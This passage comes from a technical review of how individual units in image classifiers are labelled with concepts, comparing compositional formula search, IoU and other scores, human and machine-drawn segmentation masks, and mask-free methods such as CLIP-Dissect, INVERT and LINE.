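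Mu and Andreas report neither comparison, and no published study appears to have made them for formulas of increasing length. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, a later study discussed below, applied the search to untrained networks but reported only the resulting formulas, not how the scores grew with formula length.

A theoretical result gives some idea of how far a score could depend on the particular pictures. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* derives a margin that separates the measured IoU from the true one for all candidates at once, except with probability δ:

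√( ln(2C / δ) / 2n )

C is the number of candidates, and n is the number of independent examples in the union. With a δ of 5%, moving from 1,105 single concepts to 12 billion three-concept formulas makes the margin only 1.6 times as wide, and moving to ten-concept formulas makes it 2.8 times as wide. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of C.

Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so n is probably closer to the number of pictures than to the number of pixels. If n is 5,000, the margin is 0.03 for single concepts and 0.09 for ten-concept formulas. These margins cover the worst case, and the actual error is probably smaller, but they are too large to confirm an average gain of 0.04.

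### The gain depends on the score

Makinwa and colleagues argue that IoU favours longer formulas by design, and propose a different measure, detection accuracy. This is the share of pictures containing the formula in which the unit's mask overlaps it anywhere. In the ResNet-18, the single concept scored higher for 56% of the units and the three-concept formula for 43%. In an AlexNet, the three-concept formula scored higher for 61% of the units. As formulas grew towards ten concepts, average detection accuracy in the ResNet-18 generally fell.

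Choosing formulas by detection accuracy didn't work well. When the researchers used it to select formulas from the beam, 438 of the 512 units got a single concept, and the formulas were less informative about when the network classifies pictures correctly. When they used it only to decide when to stop adding concepts, formula lengths varied more, and 245 units kept a single concept. Detection accuracy does not automatically favor longer formulas, but it also ignores the unit's activity on pixels outside the formula, so a unit active on every pixel would get a perfect score for any formula.

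Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, ran a similar search using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen picture without it. They averaged each activation map into one number, so AUC did not depend on where in the picture the unit activated. In four ImageNet models, the highest AUC usually came from a single class, not from a longer formula.

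This is because IoU counts every part of the unit's mask that the formula leaves out as an error, so adding a second type of truck can raise the score even if it fits less well than the first. AUC averages over the pictures that match the formula, so adding a class that activates the unit less strongly usually lowers the score. To get broader descriptions, Bykov and colleagues had to require that the formula match a minimum share of the pictures. For one unit, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but matched only 0.3% of the pictures. When they required at least 1%, they got a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

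Another test checks whether a formula separates the unit's activations better than chance. It assumes the formula was chosen beforehand, but a search picks the best of many, so some formulas will pass even if the unit is meaningless.

### How many units respond to unrelated things

Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged whether the concepts belonged together. They classified 40 units (31%) as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to at least some unrelated things. The other 88 fell into three groups:

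| Group | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | towers, or things found in bathrooms |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A restricted version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

A formula can point to a concept that the annotators never marked. For example, one that combines cradles, buses and fire escapes can point to vertical rails, which all three have but Broden doesn't label. To reduce the dependence on existing labels, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users name any concepts, and a segmentation model draws the masks.

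The 31% figure could be too high or too low. A concept only has to raise the IoU to enter a formula, so a ten-concept formula may contain unrelated concepts and make a unit look polysemantic when it mostly responds to one thing. But the 28 units in the second group count as meaningful only because a person found a visual theme that the words don't express, and people are good at finding themes, which was one of the objections to inspecting units by hand. If those 28 units counted as polysemantic, the share would be 53%. Asking other people to judge a mix of real formulas and formulas for random masks, without telling them which are which, would show how often people see a theme where there is none.

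### Below the strongest activations

All of these formulas describe where a unit is most active. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* also finds formulas for lower activations. It uses k-means clustering to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, called clusters. Each cluster has a mask of the pixels whose activation lies within its range, and the method finds the best formula of up to three concepts for each mask.

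As activations rose, the formulas of the ResNet-18 units often moved from general concepts to specific ones. One unit, for example, matched streets in increasingly specific settings. Lower activations also tended to cover the area around whatever triggered the higher ones. Another unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, but they warn that this judgement is subjective. A unit's five formulas can also contain up to 15 concepts in total, which leaves more room for unrelated ones than a single formula does.

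The lower activations also affect the network's predictions. Masking everything above the usual threshold changed 12.9% of the predictions, and masking the activations in a single cluster changed between 9.7% and 13.8%. The lowest cluster had the smallest effect.

In that lowest cluster, nearly all the formulas were unions of colours or other very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few appeared for many units. The researchers found the same kind of formula in every cluster of untrained networks. They call these formulas, which the search returns when activations are random, default labels.

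The table shows how often the formulas were defaults of this kind and how high the clusters scored. The ResNet-18 layer has a ReLU, so its activations near zero fall in cluster 1. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and those near zero fall in cluster 3.

| Cluster | ResNet-18: default formulas | ResNet-18: mean IoU | DenseNet-161: default formulas | DenseNet-161: mean IoU |
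|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

In both networks, the clusters with the most default formulas have the highest scores, so the least informative descriptions appear to fit best.

This happens because the chance level, which is the expected IoU for a mask unrelated to any concept, grows with the share of pixels that the formula covers. For such a mask, the search does best by covering as many pixels as it can. Joining common colours with OR does this easily, because no pixel has two colours and the areas never overlap. If three colours cover 54% of the pixels and the mask covers 34%, chance alone gives an IoU of 0.26. A score that would be impressive for a small mask can therefore be no better than chance for a large one, and comparing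 a unit's clusters by IoU makes little sense without subtracting each cluster's chance level.

### Finding the best possible formula

As the six-pixel example shows, beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula among those built by adding one concept at a time.

They divide the labelled pixels into unique elements, which have exactly one label, and common elements, which have several. The IoU then becomes

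IoU = (I_U + I_C) / (N + E_U + E_C)

N is the size of the unit's mask. I_U and I_C are the numbers of unique and common pixels that lie in both the formula and the mask. E_U and E_C are the corresponding numbers of extra pixels, which lie in the formula but not in the mask. Splitting the pixels this way doesn't change the value, but it makes it possible to predict what each connective will do.

For unique pixels, the prediction is exact. Joining two concepts with OR adds their counts, because no unique pixel belongs to both. AND removes all unique pixels, and AND NOT keeps all those the formula already covers. For common pixels, the result depends on how much the concepts overlap, so the algorithm computes lower and upper limits. Suppose the unit is active on 100 common pixels, of which 60 are "table" and 50 are "brown". "Table OR brown" must cover between 60 and 100 of them, and "table AND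 brown" between 10 and 50. The algorithm can compute these limits from the counts alone, without comparing the masks pixel by pixel.

The algorithm uses such limits to calculate the highest and lowest IoU that each unfinished formula could reach with the concepts still to be added. It always continues with the formula that has the highest possible IoU. It discards a formula when its highest possible IoU is below a score that another formula is certain to reach.

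In the six-pixel example, "lamp OR table" includes pixel 3, where the unit is inactive. AND NOT can't remove this pixel, because "table" is its only label. AND would remove it, but would also remove both lamp pixels. So no formula that begins with "lamp OR table" can score above 0.75. "Table AND dining room" scores only 0.33 but has no extra pixels, so one more concept could in principle raise its score to 1. The algorithm keeps this formula, adds "lamp" and can then discard everything that begins with "lamp OR table".

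On Broden, the algorithm took about 1.6 hours for each ResNet-18 unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. It calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that testing every formula would take about 400 million hours. They also used the limits to speed up beam search, which then took about two minutes per unit.

The table compares the guaranteed best formulas of up to three concepts with those from beam search. The scores are averages over only the units for which the two methods gave different formulas.

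| Network | Units with a different formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Some of these differences did not affect the score. In 17% of the ResNet cases and 27% of the DenseNet cases, both formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they connected the concepts. The share where beam search found a lower score is therefore about 7% for ResNet, 23% for AlexNet and 28% for DenseNet. La Rosa and Gilpin also used a beam width of five, half that of Mu and Andreas, and a wider beam should miss fewer formulas.

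The improvement over beam search, averaged over all units in a layer, is below 0.001, so beam search is safe to use for comparing networks by their mean IoU. The descriptions are less stable than the scores. For unit 39 of the ResNet, beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044, while the best formula was "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", with 0.047. The first formula suggests that the unit responds to bedrooms, and the second that it responds to several kinds of smooth surface or to unrelated things. A difference of 0.003 could easily reverse with other pictures, so the best formula for Broden is not necessarily the better description of the unit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* proposes repeating the labelling on resampled pictures and reporting a set of plausible concepts for each unit, which would reveal such near-ties.

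### Clauses that no picture tests

Formulas with equal scores can also suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to describe a unit that responds to ball pits and flowers, except in dining rooms. La Rosa and Gilpin found that no picture in the dataset is labelled as both a ball pit and a dining room. Some pictures show flowers in dining rooms, so the dataset can be used to test the exclusion only for flowers.

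Their algorithm instead returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". They consider this the correct description because the exclusion applies only to flowers. It is less likely to mislead a reader, but it fits the data no better, because both formulas have the same mask on every picture and therefore the same IoU. The formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room. Taken literally, the second formula also makes an untested prediction, that the unit would be active there. "Ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels, and ADE gives each picture only one scene, so more pictures labelled in the same way could never settle the question.

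Part of a formula can also have no effect for a purely logical reason. For another unit, beam search found the formula "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky". The formula applies to individual pixels, and a pixel on a tent is not a pixel of sky, so "NOT sky" does not exclude tents under an open sky. It only removes the sky from pictures of pastures, where the scene label covers every pixel. The best formula, "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", has the same score and makes this clearer.

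Such clauses arise because beam search can't go back and attach an exclusion to an earlier part of a formula. Researchers could detect them by counting how many pixels an exclusion removes from each concept in the formula. If it removes none from ball pits, there is no evidence for applying the exclusion to them. The same count would show whether excluding football fields for unit 106 removes many pixels or hardly any, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

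## Where the masks come from and how their errors matter

A search for the best formula can combine only concepts labeled in the images. Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept missing from Broden, even one that people could easily name. Such a unit may still pass the cutoff with the wrong label.

### Concepts that nobody marked

Bykov and colleagues labelled unit 154 of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet's own categories as concepts. The best match was "African chameleon". Earlier research had shown that ImageNet classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 photographs overlaid with random Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The best match then became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, although the network had not changed. The unit is also one of the three with the most weight in classifying a picture as a carton.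 Someone who relied on the first label would have missed that the network partly recognises cartons by their watermarks.

In this case the researchers already suspected which concept was missing from the list. Usually they don't, so a low score could mean either that the unit matches no concept people have a word for or that it matches one that isn't on the list.

Longer concept lists seem to raise alignment scores. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) searched for formulas of up to three concepts that matched the strongest activations of a scene-trained ResNet-18. The mean IoU was 0.070 with human masks for the 150 concepts of ADE20K, and 0.098 with an extended set of 847 concepts. The first mean covers 512 units and the second only 50, but this difference probably explains little of the rise, because another set of masks, with the same concepts in both tests, gave 0.065 and 0.071. Some of the gain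 may still be due to chance, because a longer list gives the search more formulas to choose from.

Annotators also choose a level of detail. If they trace only whole birds, even a unit that outlines every wing perfectly will get a low score.

### Wrong labels

Labels can also be plainly wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how much a classifier relies on a concept by covering that concept in pictures. To compare this with older methods, they used a repackaged version of Broden with 170 concepts and cropped example images instead of pixel masks. Early results were inconsistent, so they checked how well SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, could separate each concept's examples from its counterexamples. They inspected the worst cases by hand and found mislabelled images, although they had expected to find concepts that SigLIP couldn't recognise.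 They dropped 27 concepts (16%), including "clock", "mouth", "faucet" and "street".

The remaining 143 concepts may contain errors too, since the researchers checked by hand only the concepts that SigLIP handled worst. They did not examine Broden's original masks, so the finding doesn't extend to those. Repackaging could have introduced the errors, for example by cropping the wrong part of a correctly labelled picture.

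Consistent labelling errors matter more than random omissions. In the earlier worked example, lamps cover 80,000 pixels, and a unit's mask of 50,000 pixels includes 10,000 of them, for an IoU of 0.083. If annotators had overlooked a quarter of the lamps at random, the IoU would be 7,500 / 102,500, or 0.073. The IoU of a unit that matched every lamp perfectly would fall from 1 to 0.75. Random omissions therefore lower scores, especially the best ones, but they rarely change which concept scores highest for a unit. If annotators had consistently labelled faucets as "clock", however, a unit that detects faucets would get a high score and be wrongly named "clock".

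### Segmentation models as annotators

The first substitute for human masks was a segmentation model trained on a fixed list of classes, which Bau and colleagues adopted in 2020. Such a model can label only the concepts that people outlined in its training pictures, so researchers still need new annotations to test for any other concept.

Open-vocabulary segmentation removes this restriction. These models build on networks such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, so they can segment things for which they had no outlined examples. La Rosa and Gilpin mainly used CAT-Seg. The user supplies a list of concepts, and the model scores each one at every pixel and assigns the pixel to the concept with the highest score. This produces one mask per concept, and the usual search can combine these masks into formulas.

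Masks from the same list never overlap, because the model assigns each pixel only one concept per list. To let a pixel count as both "wing" and "blue", or as both "cat" and "animal", the user puts the two words on separate lists, and the model segments each picture once per list.

Users can revise the list of concepts after seeing the results. The best formula for unit 1 of the ResNet-18 included "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but the unit's pictures seemed to show shops and shop windows, which ADE20K doesn't label. When La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the formula changed and the IoU rose. The search uses an added concept only if it improves the match, so a user can't impose a label. But someone who keeps adding concepts will eventually find one that improves the match by chance, so the final list needs to be tested on pictures the user hasn't inspected.

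The model must also assign every pixel a concept from the list. If none fits, it assigns a wrong one, which La Rosa and Gilpin call a hallucination. Generic entries such as "background" help only if the model learned to use them in training. Adding one concept to the list can change the masks of unrelated concepts. Most of these models were tuned on phrases such as "a photo of a tree", so they handle objects better than patterns.

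Results on the Pascal VOC photographs are consistent with this problem. Annotators marked just 20 kinds of object and left everything else unlabelled. For the strongest activations of 50 units, human masks gave a mean IoU of 0.077, while masks from five open-vocabulary models restricted to the same 20 names gave 0.051 to 0.058. On datasets with longer lists of names, the models' scores were usually much closer to those of the human masks.

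Machine outlines are far from exact, even for familiar objects. Tokas and colleagues compared boxes drawn by Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector, with boxes drawn by people. They tested only concepts that are official classes of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The best of 16 settings gave a mean IoU of 0.67, so a unit whose mask exactly filled the human boxes would score only about 0.67 against the machine's boxes.

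### Similar scores, different labels

La Rosa and Gilpin compared all three kinds of mask on the 512 units in the ResNet-18's last convolutional layer. The human masks came from ADE20K. The fixed-list model was Mask2Former, trained on COCO. CAT-Seg received ADE20K's concept names as its list. The researchers divided each unit's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each range, as in the earlier work on activation clusters.

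| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, fixed-list model | IoU, open vocabulary | Concepts shared by human and open-vocabulary formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

The table omits range 3 because the published open-vocabulary scores for it conflict (0.130 in the main results and 0.105 in the appendix).

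The mean scores are close throughout, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that machine masks do not significantly reduce quality. But the formulas agree least in the highest range, where labels are most informative. The strong agreement in the lowest range means little because most formulas there are default labels.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. One unit was labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with machine masks, and both labels probably refer to the same sort of box. Other disagreements come from clear mistakes by the model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. In others, the unit seemed to respond to a visual pattern that was not on the list of concepts, and each set of masks led to a different, poorly fitting label.

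To measure how serious the disagreements were, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up the mismatched concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and counted how often they appeared in the same pictures:

| Relation between the mismatched concepts | Share of all concepts |
|---|---|
| A more general word covers both | 4% |
| Together in more than 75% of the pictures | 8% |
| Together in more than 50% | 17% |
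| Rarely or never together | 19% |

These shares add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of concepts that differ, so the two counts apparently use different totals. The second row includes "mountain" and "hill", as well as "traffic light" and "road". The last row is the most worrying because its concepts would give a reader a substantially different account of the unit depending on who or what drew the masks, and the IoU is little help in deciding which is right.

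The masks may not cause all of this disagreement. Many formulas score only slightly higher than the alternatives, so two searches with human masks, each on a different half of ADE20K, would also produce some disagreement. La Rosa and Gilpin don't report such a baseline.

Neither set of labels accounts for most of the units' activity. In the highest range, a unit's formula covered on average only 18% of its active pixels with human masks and 21% with open-vocabulary masks.

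### Errors that the network and the masks share

The open-vocabulary masks raised the scores in the highest range, although machine masks should lower scores if they are just noisier copies of human masks. One possible reason for the increase is that the segmentation model and the probed network make the same mistakes.

Suppose windows cover 80,000 pixels. A unit's mask covers 50,000 pixels, of which 20,000 lie on windows and 20,000 on mirrors. With correct labels, the IoU with "window" is 20,000 / 110,000, or 0.18. Now suppose a segmentation model labels all the windows correctly but also labels 30,000 pixels of mirror as "window", including the 20,000 where the unit is active. The IoU rises to 40,000 / 120,000, or 0.33. If all 30,000 mislabeled pixels had been where the unit is inactive, the IoU would have fallen to 0.14. Mislabeling mirrors where the unit is active makes it look like a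 better window detector than it is and hides its response to mirrors.

Similar training seems to produce similar masks. OpenSeed, one of the five open-vocabulary models, has the same type of backbone as Mask2Former and was also trained on COCO. In the highest range, these two gave mean scores of 0.064 and 0.065, while the other four open-vocabulary models gave 0.075 to 0.082. The probed ResNet-18 was trained on scene labels, not outlines, and probably has less in common with any of these models than they have with one another.

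The evidence so far suggests that shared errors don't inflate the averages much. On five other datasets with longer lists than Pascal VOC's, CAT-Seg masks sometimes gave higher scores than human masks and sometimes lower, but the difference was at most 0.005 in the highest range. The higher score on ADE20K could also arise without shared errors, because annotators may call the same slope a "hill" in one picture and a "mountain" in the next, while a model may use the words more consistently.

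An average can still hide large errors for individual units. To check a single label, researchers could ask people to outline the concept in a sample of pictures, including some where the unit is active but the machine's masks don't mark the concept. If the score is lower with the human outlines, the machine's masks had inflated it.

### Pool tables in a bird classifier

Sometimes no suitable human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They could probe the network with ADE20K, which has human masks but mostly shows rooms, streets and landscapes, or keep the bird photographs and use an open-vocabulary model to draw the masks. For that model, they compiled lists of species, colours, shapes, body parts and patterns, and added ADE20K's concepts to cover the backgrounds.

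Probing with ADE20K produced labels such as "car", with an IoU of 0.22, and "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. By IoU alone, "pool table" would be an excellent label, since it scores higher than the "train" unit (0.293), the best example on the Network Dissection website.

La Rosa and Gilpin blame the pool table label on hallucinations by the bird classifier, which was processing objects that don't occur in its bird photographs. But the unit really is active on pool tables in ADE20K. It may respond to something that pool tables share with bird photographs, such as an even green surface. The response could also be left over from earlier training, since bird classifiers often start from a network trained on ImageNet, which has a category for pool tables. Either way, the label describes what activates the unit in ADE20K, not in bird photographs.

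The fixed-list model had the opposite problem. Its list included "bird" but no species or body parts, and "bird" appeared in every formula. In the highest range, the formulas included 67% of a unit's active pixels on average, but the unit was active on only 3% of the area they covered. The mean IoU was 0.029. These labels were mostly correct but useless for telling units apart. The open-vocabulary masks gave more specific formulas and a mean IoU of 0.077.

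### A study with 100 participants

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked people to judge the formulas for the highest range. They recruited 100 participants with experience of AI evaluation tasks from the online platform Prolific and excluded three who finished in under ten minutes, when the median was about half an hour. Participants saw pictures in which only the unit's active regions were visible. They rated from 1 (none) to 5 (all) how many of a formula's concepts were:

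- aligned: present in at least some of the visible regions;
- precise: at the same level of detail as the things shown;
- relevant: useful for the network's task, such as telling bird species apart.

| Network | Masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classifier | human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scene classifier | fixed-list model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scene classifier | open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
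| Bird classifier | human, on ADE20K | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Bird classifier | fixed-list model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Bird classifier | open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the bird classifier, the ADE20K labels came with ADE20K pictures. Participants found these labels nearly as well aligned as the open-vocabulary labels but almost entirely irrelevant. This supports the view that a label such as "pool table" can fit the probing pictures and still reveal little about the network's task.

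The open-vocabulary labels were highly relevant partly because the researchers had filled the lists with terms for describing birds. The study also failed to penalise the word "bird". Many of the visible regions showed only a head or a wing, yet the fixed-list labels scored about as well on precision as the open-vocabulary ones. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that participants hesitated to give the lowest rating to a single word that was slightly too general.

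The comparison is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Each question concerned a different unit, and no two methods labelled the same unit. The 60 questions per network were divided among three methods and three kinds of rating, so each average appears to rest on only six or seven units. More participants would make the ratings of those units more reliable but would not show whether other units are similar.

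The test did use a random sample of pictures from the highest activation range, not just the few that activated the unit most, which made it fairer. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* to the more common practice of comparing labels with people's descriptions of the top pictures, because those pictures may not represent how the unit behaves overall.

### Labelling units without masks

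Other methods avoid masks by treating each picture as a whole. They usually average a unit's activation map into one number, which loses the size and location of the active region. On a 7 by 7 grid, a map with 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a map with 1 at every position. The first could come from a unit that responds strongly to one small object, and the second from a unit that responds weakly to the whole picture.

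*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs only unlabelled pictures and a list of words. CLIP turns each picture i into a vector Iᵢ and each word j into a vector Tⱼ. Their inner product measures how well the word fits the picture:

Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ

Each word therefore has a profile, its list of scores over all the pictures. The unit's profile is its average activation on each picture. The method labels the unit with the word whose profile is most similar to the unit's. In a collection of street photographs, "road" and "car" would have similar profiles, so the method could easily confuse them. It also replaces errors in the masks with errors made by CLIP.

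Bykov and colleagues developed Inverse Recognition (INVERT), which needs pictures with whole-picture labels and returns a formula, its AUC and the result of a significance test. They compared it with Network Dissection on units whose correct names were known, the outputs of trained networks. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the outputs correctly, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection.

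Location may still be useful. A classifier's output is one number per picture, so it has no map to compare with a mask, and the researchers had to make the masks from bounding boxes. In two segmentation networks, whose outputs have maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. Those outputs are easy cases, however, because each was trained to match one labelled class. A hidden unit that responds to roads but is often active in "car" pictures is a harder case.

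Whole-picture methods are the natural choice for layers without maps. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled 64 such units in a scene classifier. Their program used lists of the objects in each picture and a hierarchy of concepts from Wikipedia to find concepts that separated pictures that strongly activated a unit from those that barely did. They tested each label by searching for it on Google Images. For 32 units, at least 80% of the pictures found activated the unit.

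More than half of the 32 units were not specific to their labels, since they were also active on most of the pictures found with other units' labels. In a second test, on separate pictures, one unit labelled "cars" was active on 95% of the car pictures and 73% of the others, and its activations were not significantly stronger on cars. A unit labelled "toilet tissue" passed both tests, but without a map we can't tell whether it responds to the paper, the toilet or bathrooms in general.

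### Generating new labels

Methods that need no masks can still miss concepts if they choose labels from a fixed list of words. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest new labels. It first measures how strongly each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories activates a unit. The language model receives a selection of the category names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then makes five pictures of that concept, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that summarises the best three, and the concept with the highest score becomes the label.

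On average, 25% of the final labels were not on the starting list. For one unit, "pool table" was among the best initial matches, but "weightlifting" scored higher. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the summary "table-based exercise" captures the unit's broader theme, but it scored lower than "weightlifting".

They evaluated the labels with the method of Kopf and colleagues, which generates pictures of a label and calculates an AUC for how well the unit's activations separate them from ordinary photographs. Kopf and colleagues had tested the method on ImageNet classifiers' output units, whose correct names are known. In a ResNet-18, correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 and random names 0.47. Labels from LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT.

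LINE had an advantage because it used the same image generator as the evaluation. With a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test without generated images. They used SigLIP to estimate how well a unit's label fits each photograph in a dataset, then correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. LINE again did best, but its average correlation was only 0.047, compared with 0.024 for both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The labels thus name something that strongly activates the unit but barely predict how its activation varies across ordinary photographs. Errors in SigLIP's estimates or the rarity of many concepts may partly explain the low correlations.

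The score also leaves out everything else that activates the unit. A unit that responds equally to barbells and birthday cakes could be labelled "weightlifting" with no penalty for responding to cakes. A generated picture of weightlifting also contains people, benches and a gym as well as barbells, so the score doesn't show which of them activates the unit.

Editing pictures can recover some of this information. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove a volcano from a photograph, the activation of a unit labelled "volcano" fell almost to zero, which suggests that the unit was responding to the volcano rather than the surrounding landscape. The editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves visible traces, which makes the test less clear.

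Another method, Describe-and-Dissect, crops each picture to the unit's active region before describing it. Its AUC was lower than LINE's in every network, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that crops are hard to interpret and lead to vague labels such as "various perched creatures". In their correlation test, however, the labels from crops did better in the two networks trained on scenes, with average correlations of 0.064 and 0.057, compared with 0.051 and 0.036 for LINE's.

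## How intersection over union compares with other scores

For the same images and labels, a unit's best label can depend on which score is used. Network Dissection picks the label with the highest IoU, Bykov and colleagues pick the one with the highest AUC, and Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels by correlation. These scores penalize different mistakes, and only some need a threshold.

### One unit, nine scores

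Suppose a researcher runs an image classifier on eight pictures, four of which contain a dog, and counts a unit as active when its activation is above 5. With pixel labels, each column would stand for a pixel instead of a picture.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | yes | yes | | yes | | yes | | |
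| Active | yes | yes | yes | | | | | |

| Score | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of active pictures that show a dog | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of dog pictures that activate the unit | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| IoU | active dog pictures, divided by pictures that are active or show a dog | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | share of pictures where label and unit agree | 5/8 = 0.63 |
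| AUC | chance that a random dog picture activates the unit more than a random other picture | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| AUPRC | area under the precision-recall curve | 0.85 |
| Correlation | how closely activation and label rise and fall together | 0.54 |
| Cosine similarity | the same, without first subtracting the averages | 0.79 |

The first five scores need the threshold and the last four don't. To get the AUPRC, we lower the threshold step by step and note the precision each time the unit picks up another dog picture. This gives 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. For correlation, we write the labels as c (1 for a dog, 0 otherwise) and the activations as a:

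r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² )

where ā and c̄ are the averages.

Oikarinen and colleagues swap some of these names because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit is active. They use "recall" for the share of active pictures that contain the concept, which most researchers call precision, and "precision" for ordinary recall. Their AUC and AUPRC also use the label to predict the unit's activity, and they call the ordinary versions "inverse".

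### F1 and IoU always rank labels alike

Let I be the number of pictures or pixels in both masks and U the number in at least one. The sizes of the two masks add up to U + I, because this sum counts the shared part twice. F1 is twice the shared part divided by that sum:

F1 = 2I / (U + I) = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so a unit gets the same label under either score. F1 gives larger numbers. The train unit's IoU of 0.293 corresponds to an F1 of 0.45, and the IoU cutoff of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.08.

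Average IoU and average F1 can rank groups of units differently. For example, two units with IoUs of 0 and 0.5 have a higher average IoU than two units that both have an IoU of 0.24 (0.25 against 0.24), but a lower average F1 (0.33 against 0.39).

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a hypothetical unit that responds to pets. Its six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the dogs and the cat activate it. In ordinary terms, its scores are:

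| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't tell "pet" from "animal", and recall can't tell "pet" from "dog". IoU gives a perfect score only to "pet".

The researchers turned this example into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 scores. In the missing-labels test, they deleted each of a concept's labels with probability one half, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random inputs until the concept had twice as many, which made it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers measured the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in eight sets of units from image and language models. A score passed if this share exceeded 90% in both tests, for these units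 and also for simulated units that match their concept exactly.

| Score | Name in the paper | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC, label predicts unit | AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| AUPRC, unit predicts label | inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |
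| Precision | recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, label predicts unit | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, unit predicts label | inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Accuracy | accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only the first five passed. The ordinary AUPRC came close, failing only for simulated units whose concept appears in half of the inputs.

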